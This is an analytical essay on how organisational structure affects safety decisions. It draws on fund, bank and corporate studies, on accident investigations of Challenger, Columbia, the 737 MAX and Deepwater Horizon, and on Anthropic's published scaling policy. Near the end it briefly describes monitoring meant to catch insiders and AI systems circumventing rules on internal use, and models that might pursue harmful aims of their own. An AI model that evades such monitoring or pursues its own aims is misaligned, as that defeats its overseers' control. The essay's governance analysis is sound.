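A company's records rarely show the projects it turned down, which makes wrongful rejections hard to count. Mutual funds are an exception. Their quarterly filings list the stocks they own, so researchers can also see which stocks they could have bought but did not. Csaszar's *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (2012) used these filings for the first large test of Sah and Stiglitz's theory, covering 153,457 stock purchases by 609 American funds between late 2004 and early 2007.

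Csaszar sorted the funds using the research firm Morningstar's descriptions of how they were managed. In some funds, one manager made every decision. In others, several managers each ran part of the portfolio and could buy stocks alone. In still others, all the managers had to agree. He called these last funds "centralised", although they gave a veto to more people than the others did.

He counted a purchase as an error if the stock did worse over the next quarter than the average of the stocks the fund might have bought. Failing to buy a stock that did better than that average was the opposite error. Some funds choose from harder lists than others, so he compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios containing the same number of stocks from its list. The scores below show how many standard deviations a fund's errors were above or below those of the random portfolios, so lower scores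 are better.

| Who can approve a purchase | Funds | Stocks bought per quarter | Score for missing good stocks | Score for buying bad stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| A single manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| All managers together | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

Csaszar found, as Sah and Stiglitz had predicted, that funds that let any manager buy alone missed fewer good stocks than funds that required agreement, but bought more bad ones. Both differences remained after he adjusted for the fund's size, its parent company's size, its type of investment and its exposure to market swings.

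But the difference between funds with a single manager and those that required everyone's agreement could have been chance, although the single-manager funds scored between the other two groups, as predicted. This comparison is the closest to the choice between a chief executive who decides alone and a panel whose members each have a veto. The study's support for the theory is therefore weakest on the comparison that would be most useful to an AI developer.

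The two scores add up to nearly zero for all three kinds of fund. The voting rule changed the mix of errors without improving the funds' overall judgment. The mix hardly matters to a fund, because missing a dollar of profit costs as much as losing a dollar. It would matter a great deal to a developer for which one dangerous release does far more damage than one needless delay.

The effects were small, and structure and the other factors together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in either kind of error. Csaszar argued that this was to be expected because stock prices are nearly unpredictable, and that structure should matter more where good judgment affects the outcome more. His argument seems plausible, but fund data cannot confirm it.

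Structure made no difference to errors in selling. Fund managers told Csaszar that they discuss purchases carefully but often leave sales to stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a stock if its price falls to a set level. When a rule set in advance determines the decision, the number of people who would otherwise have had to agree matters less. An AI developer could similarly commit to withdrawing a model if a certain kind of incident occurred. Such a rule would be harder to apply than a stop-loss order because a model's danger, unlike a stock's price, isn't measured minute by minute.

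Csaszar's main problem was that funds almost never change their structure. Of 500 funds that Morningstar described, only four changed theirs in 2007. He therefore could not compare the same fund before and after a change, which made it hard to separate the effect of structure from managers' own preferences. Managers who like to take risks may prefer funds where they can act alone. When Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they worked together, Csaszar also assumed that they decided unanimously, but some of those teams may have had a dominant member.

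A dominant member seems to affect a team's performance. Patel, Sarkissian and Xia found that mutual fund teams with a more equal structure tended to earn higher returns and choose stocks more skilfully than hierarchical ones, according to Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers*.

Errors in the records can also hide the effects of structure. Earlier studies had found no benefit from running a fund with a team. Patel and Sarkissian (2017), in *To Group or Not to Group*, traced this finding to two widely used databases whose records of who managed each fund often differed from official filings. The errors hid up to half a percentage point of the effect of teams on returns. Researchers could easily make similar mistakes about AI developers, which disclose much less about who makes decisions than funds that must file regular reports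 with a regulator.

### Stock options and product recalls

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. The executive profits if the share price rises and does not use the option if it falls. Boards grant options to make cautious chief executives bolder. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak, of the University of Notre Dame, studied whether the bolder executives also made more dangerous mistakes.

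*Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes a study of 386 chief executives of companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. The study measured stock options as a share of each executive's pay over two years and checked whether the company recalled a product the following year. Companies that paid a larger share in options had more recalls. According to a passage quoted in *Stock options* (2016), a corporate responsibility blog post, raising the share of options from 25 to 75 percent of pay raised the probability of a recall by 35 percent. If that is a relative increase, a company with a 10 percent chance of a recall would then have a 13.5 percent chance.

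Recalls are closer to AI safety than stock returns are, because a faulty drug or medical device harms its users. But they are an ambiguous measure. A company that looks hard for faults and admits them quickly may recall more products than a careless one. Perhaps boards that want fast growth also tend to pay in options and rush products to market, in which case changing the pay alone would not make the products safer. The researchers' explanation is that options lead chief executives to favour aggressiveness over thoroughness, which is consistent with the pay having come before the recalls.

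The link was strongest for chief executives who were new to the job and almost absent for founders. Adam Wowak suggested that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. This is compatible with the finding that founder-led companies have more volatile results, since founders may take big risks for reasons other than pay. Redesigning the chief executive's pay might therefore do little to change safety decisions at a developer run by one of its founders, such as Anthropic.

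Gilroy also reports that companies had largely moved away from options by 2015, often replacing them with shares that executives must earn by staying for several years or meeting targets. An executive who owns shares loses money when a risk goes wrong, but still bears little of the harm to people outside the company.

### Risk officers at American banks

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers study whether strong internal controls help in a crisis. Banks had taken similar kinds of risk with very different results. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether banks had done better if they had a powerful chief risk officer, the executive in charge of managing risk across the company.

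The study covered 72 publicly listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78 percent of the assets of the American banking system at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, it measured the strength and independence of each company's risk management with a six-part index. Four parts concern the risk officer: whether the company had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the company's five highest-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee responsible for risk: whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than such committees usually did.

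In 1994, 40 percent of the companies had a risk officer, and by 2008 all did. Many of these officers had modest standing. Over the whole period, the officer was among the company's five best-paid people in about a fifth of the yearly observations. In 69 percent of the observations, no independent director on the risk committee had experience in finance.

Ellul and Yerramilli were mainly interested in very large losses, which they measured as the average fall in a bank's stock on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. The typical fall was 4.7 percent. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, the fall in the next year was 13.2 percent smaller, which would reduce a typical fall to about 4.1 percent. This estimate compares each bank with itself over time. A simpler comparison between banks gave a reduction of 5.4 percent.

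Banks with stronger controls before the crisis also did better during it. A bank whose index in 2005 and 2006 was one standard deviation higher had 10.6 percent smaller losses on its worst days in 2007 and 2008. Such banks also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better stock returns. Ellul and Yerramilli urged caution about the size of these effects, because the comparison cannot account for every difference between the banks.

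It is less clear how the risk officers achieved this. They may have kept their banks from buying too many of the mortgage-backed securities at the centre of the crisis, but the evidence for this depends on how the largest banks are treated. Those banks held far more of these securities than their size alone would suggest, and once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for that, the link between risk controls and holdings was no longer statistically significant. They also found no link between risk controls and the volume of derivatives trading. The index does not record whether a risk officer ever stopped a deal.

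A bank's caution might also lead it to appoint a strong risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, without the officer making any difference. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the worst losses did not strengthen their controls the most, as would be expected if banks learned from experience, and their controls remained weaker than those of other banks over the following decade. Ellul and Yerramilli took this as a sign that a bank's approach to risk is fairly fixed.

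Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of a fixed culture, but not the effect of a change in the bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive who dislikes risk might cut the bank's exposure and promote the risk officer in the same year. Further tests suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli accepted that it is very difficult to separate them from the risk officer's own influence. They cite a study by Keys and colleagues, which found that lenders whose risk managers earned a larger share of top executives' pay had lower default rates on the mortgages they issued.

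Banks with strong controls had better stock returns than other banks during the crisis, but not in ordinary years. Investors apparently saw little value in a strong risk officer until the danger had arrived. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety may face the same problem. As long as nothing goes badly wrong, its chief executive will find it hard to show shareholders what they are getting for the money.

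Banks also seemed to treat different safeguards as substitutes. Banks with more directors experienced in finance, or with more capital to absorb losses, tended to have weaker risk management. Someone who ranked banks by the power of their risk officers alone would have missed this. The same could happen with AI developers if, for example, one has a strong safety officer and another has a board that understands the technology.

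### Whom the risk officer reports to

A well-paid risk officer can still depend on the person whose plans he or she is supposed to question. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied a sample of up to 372 American banks and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors performed better in the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Their measures of performance included the return to an investor who held the bank's stock throughout the crisis.

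This study is the closest statistical evidence on whether a safety officer should report to the chief executive or to the board. An officer who reports to the board can deliver bad news without the chief executive's consent and may be harder to retaliate against. But the study covers one crisis, and a board that asks its risk officer to report directly is probably more interested in risk to begin with. Such a board might have kept its bank out of trouble under either arrangement.

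The bank studies do not settle whether a risk officer needs seniority or independence more. Ellul and Yerramilli measured rank and pay, which reflect an officer's standing among the managers who make the deals, while Aebi and colleagues measured independence from the chief executive. An officer who reports only to the board might be free to object but learn about a deal too late, while a senior member of the chief executive's team might hear of it early but be reluctant to object. A company can try to combine the two by giving the officer executive rank and direct access to the board.

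### How many people report to the chief executive

Span of control is the number of people who report directly to one manager. NBER's *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary of research by Rajan and Wulf, puts the average for chief executives of large American companies at four people in 1986 and seven in the early 2000s. Rajan and Wulf used a pay survey of more than 300 companies, with an average of almost 50,000 employees each. As the companies became flatter, the gaps in salary and bonus between levels grew, and stock and options spread to more employees.

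Guadalupe, Li and Wulf found in *Who Lives in the C-Suite* that most of the new positions in top management went to functional managers, who run one activity, such as finance or law, across the whole company. A chief safety officer is a functional manager, so having one report to the chief executive fits a broad trend and need not reflect any special concern about safety.

Competition helps to explain why spans widened. Guadalupe and Wulf, in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used trade liberalisation as a natural experiment, since it exposed companies to more foreign competition for reasons unrelated to their management structure. Between 1986 and 1999, companies facing more competition removed layers between the chief executive and division heads, and more managers reported directly to the chief executive. They also paid division managers more and tied their pay more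 closely to results. This is the best causal evidence in the research on spans, and it suggests that rivalry between AI developers may change their management structure as well as speed up their releases.

A wide span of control can be good or bad for safety. If the safety officer reports directly to the chief executive, nobody in between can soften a warning or decide not to pass it on. The chief executive can also ask questions and judge how worried the officer is. If the chief executive has fewer direct reports, the safety team might report to the head of research, who wants the next model finished.

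A chief executive with more direct reports has less time for each. One who spends 20 hours a week with them can give five hours each to four people but less than three hours each to seven. There are also more possible disputes, because four people form six pairs and seven people form 21, and only the chief executive has authority over both sides. A safety officer who reports to the chief executive may then have to settle most disputes with the product chief informally, because the chief executive has no time to hear them.

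In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded superior interferes less and her subordinates show more initiative. That helps safety if the subordinate with more freedom is the safety officer, but harms it if that subordinate is the head of a product team in a hurry. The studies by Rajan, Guadalupe, Li and Wulf cover how and why spans widened but not whether accidents or losses followed, so they cannot show whether wider spans help or harm safety. The number of people who report to the chief executive probably matters less for safety than whether the safety officer can get a decision from the chief executive when one is needed.

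### From banks and funds to AI developers

The fund study's most transferable finding is the direction in which a voting rule shifts errors, since it held among real managers with their own rivalries and habits. The fund data cannot show how large the shift would be at an AI developer. Fund managers make many purchases every quarter and soon learn how each one turned out, whereas an AI developer makes only a few major releases a year and does not learn how the models it holds back would have turned out.

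The effects found for founders and powerful chief executives probably run in the same direction at AI developers too. But the companies that Adams and colleagues studied were 55 years old on average, while many AI developers are young. A founder's influence may be even greater at a company that has never had another leader.

Banks are a better comparison in some ways, since they take risks that can harm people outside the company. But the bank studies measured losses to shareholders, which were frequent enough to track every year. A severe AI accident might happen once or never, and might mostly harm people outside the company. A risk officer who is good at reducing ordinary losses may not be able to prevent a disaster that has never happened before.

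Bank risk officers also have much better tools than AI safety officers, including long records of past losses and accepted measures of risk, both of which regulators demand. Even so, Ellul and Yerramilli quote Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying that senior managers at some firms did not fully appreciate their exposure to subprime mortgages. An AI safety officer often has only new tests and an argument about what they mean, and so is easier to overrule than a bank risk officer who can point to a breached limit. Independence also matters more for the AI safety officer, whose conclusions depend heavily on personal judgment, because colleagues can sway a judgment more easily than a measurement.

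Finally, there are too few AI developers to repeat these studies on them. Suppose that 10 percent of companies with one structure have a serious incident each year, compared with 13.5 percent of companies with another, the same gap as in the recall example. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual standard of significance, a researcher would need about 1,300 yearly observations of each structure. Collecting them from twelve developers, six with each structure, would take about 220 years.

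For rarer accidents, even a spotless record provides little evidence about risk. If each of twelve developers independently had a 1 percent chance of a severe accident every year, the chance of no severe accidents in five years would be 55 percent. If six of them had a 2 percent annual chance instead, the chance of no severe accidents would still be 40 percent.

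## Accident investigations in spaceflight, aviation and oil drilling

The bank studies could not show whether a risk officer had ever stopped a deal. Accident investigators can often answer that kind of question, because they interview the people involved and read what those people wrote at the time.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) examined NASA's decision to launch.

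The day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had got past the main seal. The engineers feared that colder, stiffer rings would seal too late. In a teleconference with Marshall that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

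George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol had a veto in practice. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. The most senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed.

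Lund testified that he and his colleagues normally had to show that the boosters were ready to fly, but that evening they were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. Boisjoly admitted at the time that he could not quantify his concern, and soot had also got past a seal on a warm launch, at 75°F. But nobody set out all the earlier flights by temperature. All four with O-rings at 63°F or below had shown heat damage, compared with three of the twenty warmer flights.

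The officials with the authority to launch never heard about the argument over the O-rings. At about 11:30 that night, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, spoke to the head of the shuttle programme, Arnold Aldrich. The launch rules required them to discuss the weather in the recovery area, so Mulloy warned that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the O-rings, because no launch rule covered the temperature of the joint and he considered the matter settled at his level. The launch director later told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched had he known.

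NASA had called off a launch the day before because of crosswinds, and nobody had needed to prove that the wind would destroy the shuttle. Mulloy objected that Thiokol's 53°F limit was a new launch rule, proposed on the eve of a launch. If the limit had been agreed months earlier, anyone who wanted to waive it would have had to show that launching below 53°F was safe.

Even a formal limit would not have been enough if one manager could waive it quietly. After O-ring damage on a 1985 flight, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row. Aldrich and his superior did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Contractors and managers at four levels certified Challenger as ready without mentioning the O-ring problem in their paperwork. This was a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense, but the upper levels relied on what the lower levels told them, so the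 extra reviews added little protection.

NASA also had safety staff, but nobody invited them to the teleconference. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. The Rogers Commission found that one of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality reported to the director whose department developed the hardware. The Commission recommended a new safety office, independent of NASA's programmes, whose head would report directly to the administrator.

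### Columbia

NASA created the office that year, but its head never received direct authority over safety work, and safety staff still relied on the programmes and field centres for money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) includes this in the background to the loss of a second shuttle. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew.

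The Board's chapter *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) recounts that the shuttle's original design rules did not allow the tank to shed foam. But foam came off often, the shuttles kept landing safely, and managers came to see it as a maintenance problem. A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team wanted military images of the wing in orbit, but the shuttle's managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

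Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, told reporters she had never received a formal request for images, according to Spaceflight Now. She had accepted a hurried Boeing-led analysis that concluded the foam did not endanger the flight. The analysts had used a computer model designed for debris about 400 times smaller. Ham's team heard a three-minute version of the analysts' 40-minute briefing to engineers at mission control.

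NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the Board concluded that NASA did not work this way in practice. Safety staff attended the important meetings and said very little. The shuttle programme bought their services from NASA's centres and decided how much to buy, so the staff depended financially on the managers they were checking and lacked the means to do their own analysis. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

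The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready. Warwick reported that Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Such an authority has a stronger position than a safety office that argues its case in someone else's meeting, because a programme manager whose shuttle breaks a standard needs a waiver, and the authority can refuse to give one.

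### What NASA built afterwards

NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 to run independent tests and analysis. In 2005 it gave technical authority to its chief engineer. Soon afterwards it moved much of that authority to the engineering departments of its field centres and funded it separately from the programmes. An engineer who disagrees with a programme manager can now appeal up the chain as far as the administrator.

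In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still damage it. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle could not safely return. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew about the objections when he made his decision.

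The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the new structure worked. Defense Daily's *Shuttle Columbia inquiry offers sobering grist for aviation safety at large* reports that NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68 percent.

In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the space station. Boeing considered it safe for the return trip, but NASA decided to bring it back empty, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. Starliner landed intact, so a crew would probably have survived. However, NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that it had another propulsion failure on the way down and lacked some of its backup thrusters. NASA's decision was sensible given what it knew beforehand.

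NASA's later investigation was nonetheless harsh about the whole programme. The administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in February 2026 that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership rather than hardware, according to Scientific American. ClickOrlando (2026) reported that he also said NASA should have classed the flight as a serious mishap from the start, and that he blamed the delay on internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule. The Columbia Board had wanted to take certain powers away from people with a schedule to meet, including the power to decide what counts as an anomaly.

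In its 2025 report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress set up after a fatal fire in 1967, listed technical authority among NASA's biggest challenges, according to NASA. The panel's principles for this authority include adequate resources and independence from cost and schedule pressure, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*. Resources may be harder to protect than independence. A separate budget line does not help much if the experienced engineers have left, and GAO's *NASA* (2026) found that NASA cut its workforce by more than 20 percent in 2025.

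### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, but it delegates much of that work to employees of the manufacturer, who act as the FAA's authorised representatives while the company pays them.

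In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing but did not report them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address the concerns, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of a congressional investigation. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and the law did not require it to.

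The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) treats the representatives' position as a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing," according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The best-known of those disputes concerned rudder cables and lightning protection rather than MCAS, so they show how the FAA treated its experts but did not cause the crashes.

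In December 2020, Congress prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives, gave the FAA a say in who could do the job, and ordered an expert review of the system. The review panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for interference by moving the representatives under different managers, but that it could still retaliate against them through their salaries and the order of furloughs.

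### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting a huge oil spill. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig and employed most of the drilling crew. Earlier that evening, the crew had tested whether cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They released the pressure and watched whether it came back. It would have stayed at zero in a sealed well, but it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe.

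*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, described how the crew explained away the pressure in the drill pipe. A Transocean supervisor attributed it to a "bladder effect" from heavy fluid higher up. The crew repeated the test on a second pipe, which showed no flow, and BP's managers on the rig accepted the result even though the drill pipe still read 1,400 psi.

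Everyone on the rig had the right to stop work, but someone first had to conclude that the test had failed. Neither the regulator nor the two companies had a written procedure for interpreting it, and nothing required the crew to report the strange reading to engineers on shore. Unlike the Thiokol engineers, who saw the danger but lost the argument, the people who accepted the test seem to have believed their explanation of the reading, so they would have seen no reason to stop work.

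Fear of reprisals may also have contributed. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46 percent of the crew members questioned felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the reviewers who conducted the survey also rated the rig as relatively strong in many aspects of safety management. On the day of the explosion, executives were on board to praise the crew for seven years without an accident that made a worker miss a day of work.

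The Commission proposed a safety regulator insulated from politics and from the collection of oil revenue. The government split up the old agency, which had both regulated safety and collected revenue. In 2013 the new regulator made stop-work authority a legal requirement offshore. Any worker may halt a task that poses an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and one designated person decides when it can resume. The rule makes it easier to stop work than to restart it, but it still depends on somebody recognising the danger.

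### The Qualified Person

Medicine makers in the European Union must have each batch certified before they sell it, rather than rely on someone to speak up about a problem. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's medicines code, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with the degree and practical experience the Directive sets out. The Qualified Person must certify in a register that the batch complies with the law and with the product's marketing authorisation, the regulator's approval of that medicine.

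The main protection is that a batch cannot be sold without a Qualified Person's signature. A Qualified Person who has doubts can block the sale by not signing, without having to win an argument or prove that the batch would hurt anyone. A chief executive without the qualifications cannot sign instead. If the company replaces the Qualified Person unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately. Authorities can suspend or discipline a Qualified Person who neglects these duties, so giving in to a manager also carries a professional risk.

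The company still chooses and pays its Qualified Person, and the Directive contains no special protection against dismissal. A company with several Qualified Persons could take a doubtful batch to whichever is more likely to approve it. The earlier example of a chief executive who replaces objectors and asks again has the same weakness, though here the second person risks their career by signing. An owner with the right qualifications may even act as Qualified Person for their own company.

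The Qualified Person only checks whether a batch matches the marketing authorisation, in which the regulator has already approved the medicine and specified how the company must make it. Frontier AI has no equivalent authorisation, so a safety officer given the same power to withhold a signature would also have to judge what counts as a safe model. A chief executive could dispute that judgment much more easily than a failed laboratory test.

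### Warnings that came to nothing

A misplaced burden of proof is the clearest recurring factor. Both shuttle investigations found engineers trying to prove danger to managers who should have been asking for proof of safety. Changing this is inexpensive because it requires a rule about what happens when the evidence is unclear, rather than a new department. But the rule causes delays, and someone must have the power to enforce it against a manager with a deadline.

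An independent budget matters because it lets safety staff gather their own evidence. On Columbia's mission, they attended meetings but could not run their own analysis. A separate route to the top also helps, and the bank study in which risk officers reporting to the board did better supports this. But people often do not use such a route. Boisjoly said that he accepted management's right to decide, and engineers worried about Columbia's wing sent one another e-mails that never reached Ham's team. People would need less courage if a rule automatically sent every waiver and objection to the top.

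The evidence on protection from dismissal is weaker. The surveys at Boeing and on the rig show that people feared reprisals, but not that this fear caused either disaster. Neither shuttle investigation's findings depend on anyone having been threatened with dismissal. At Thiokol, pressure from an important customer was enough to make managers reverse their advice against launching.

Hindsight makes all these warnings look clearer than they were. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, when Columbia flew, NASA's critical items list included 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Managers had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. If a different part had failed, investigators would have found a different waiver, but NASA could never have flown the shuttle if it had stopped the programme for every waiver.

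The same structures also produced many safe flights. NASA's flawed review process approved 24 successful launches before Challenger, including the six for which Mulloy had waived the constraint. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* points out that delegating certification to a manufacturer's employees is nearly universal, and the FAA replied to the House committee that its process had consistently produced safe aircraft. So these structures make it less likely that anyone will stop a rare bad decision, even though an accident remains unlikely on any given day.

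A run of good luck can even weaken the checks, because people gradually come to treat an anomaly as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance" (NASA, *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, 2006). Columbia's last flight was the seventh known to lose foam from that part of the tank, according to a case study by NASA (2013). A manager who dismissed the danger each time would have been right six times out of seven. With seven lives at stake, it would still have been better to ground the shuttle after each loss until engineers understood the problem, even though this would have caused several needless delays.

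Accident investigations cannot establish how often a given management structure leads to accidents. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board came closest by comparing rocket launches. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit body free of schedule and cost pressure, independently verifies launches for the US Air Force, and 2.9 percent of those rockets failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial ones. The Board credited the verification, but the two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets. A better test would count every objection, including those that managers overruled without any harm and those that stopped a launch unnecessarily. Investigators rarely have such a record because few organisations keep one until after an accident, but an AI developer could start one with its next release.

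## What the developers' written rules say

A developer can use its safety framework to specify in advance who must hear an objection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their procedures in some detail. Anthropic requires two people to approve its main risk assessment, while OpenAI leaves the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses.

Companies can change their frameworks quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

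### Two signatures at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model Anthropic has released and the riskiest of those it uses only internally. It must explain whether the company believes the benefits justify the risks.

Experts at Anthropic draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. Once they have approved the report, they promptly send it, with their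 decision and the internal comments, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of the company's directors.

Sending the comments with the report deals with one of the failures behind the Challenger accident, in which the officials who could have stopped the launch never heard about the engineers' objections. An Anthropic engineer's written criticism should reach the directors without the engineer having to bypass anyone, but it arrives after the decision. A director who agrees with the engineer must then persuade colleagues to reverse an approval, which is harder than withholding one.

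Since both the chief executive and the RSO must approve the report, either can presumably block it. The policy does not specify how to resolve a disagreement between them, who appoints or can dismiss the RSO, or whom the RSO reports to. Suppose, as in the earlier invented examples, that each independently approves an unsafe model with probability 0.2. They would both approve 4 percent of unsafe models. If the chief executive can replace an objecting RSO once and ask the successor, the share rises to 7.2 percent.

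Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives reports of violations. These duties give one person a lot of influence over what the rules mean in a particular case. As a check, staff can report a violation to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and the board gets a quarterly update on all reports of violations. At least one board member receives any complaint about the RSO's own conduct, but the policy has no equivalent rule for complaints about the chief executive.

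About once a year, an outside party also reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could find that the RSO never signed a report, but would not judge whether the RSO was right to sign one.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received it. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information relevant to the risks was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Other cleared staff still get a version with few redactions. Although the readers have no vote, having many of them makes it harder for an executive to hide a weak argument.

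### Releases and internal use between reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports periodically, not with every release. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of that model. The RSO is responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic must obtain two signatures for each periodic report and then inform the board and the LTBT, but it sets out no equivalent procedure for the separate analyses.

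The rules for internal deployment leave more to the company's judgment. A risk report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either because it might pursue harmful aims of its own or because it could automate research. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this test.

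If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days begin when the company reaches that conclusion, not when staff start using the model. The next risk report must also explain how Anthropic decided to deploy such models internally and whether those decisions still look reasonable. This review is useful for learning from mistakes, but it comes after people have made the decisions and perhaps acted on them for months.

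The policy does not specifically authorize anyone to stop a training run or withdraw a released model. The chief executive and the RSO could presumably do either, since they decide on development and deployment plans. An engineer who saw something alarming at night would not learn from the policy whom to call or whether to shut the model down first.

Anthropic recommends a standard for the whole industry that would also limit the chief executive. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. According to Anthropic, this will probably require controls or monitoring that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development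 and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, but it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard on its own.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

In April 2026, version 3.2 of the policy gave the LTBT the power to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, required its approval of the reviewers and entitled it to regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can therefore get a second opinion that the executives did not ask for, from reviewers the executives cannot choose alone.

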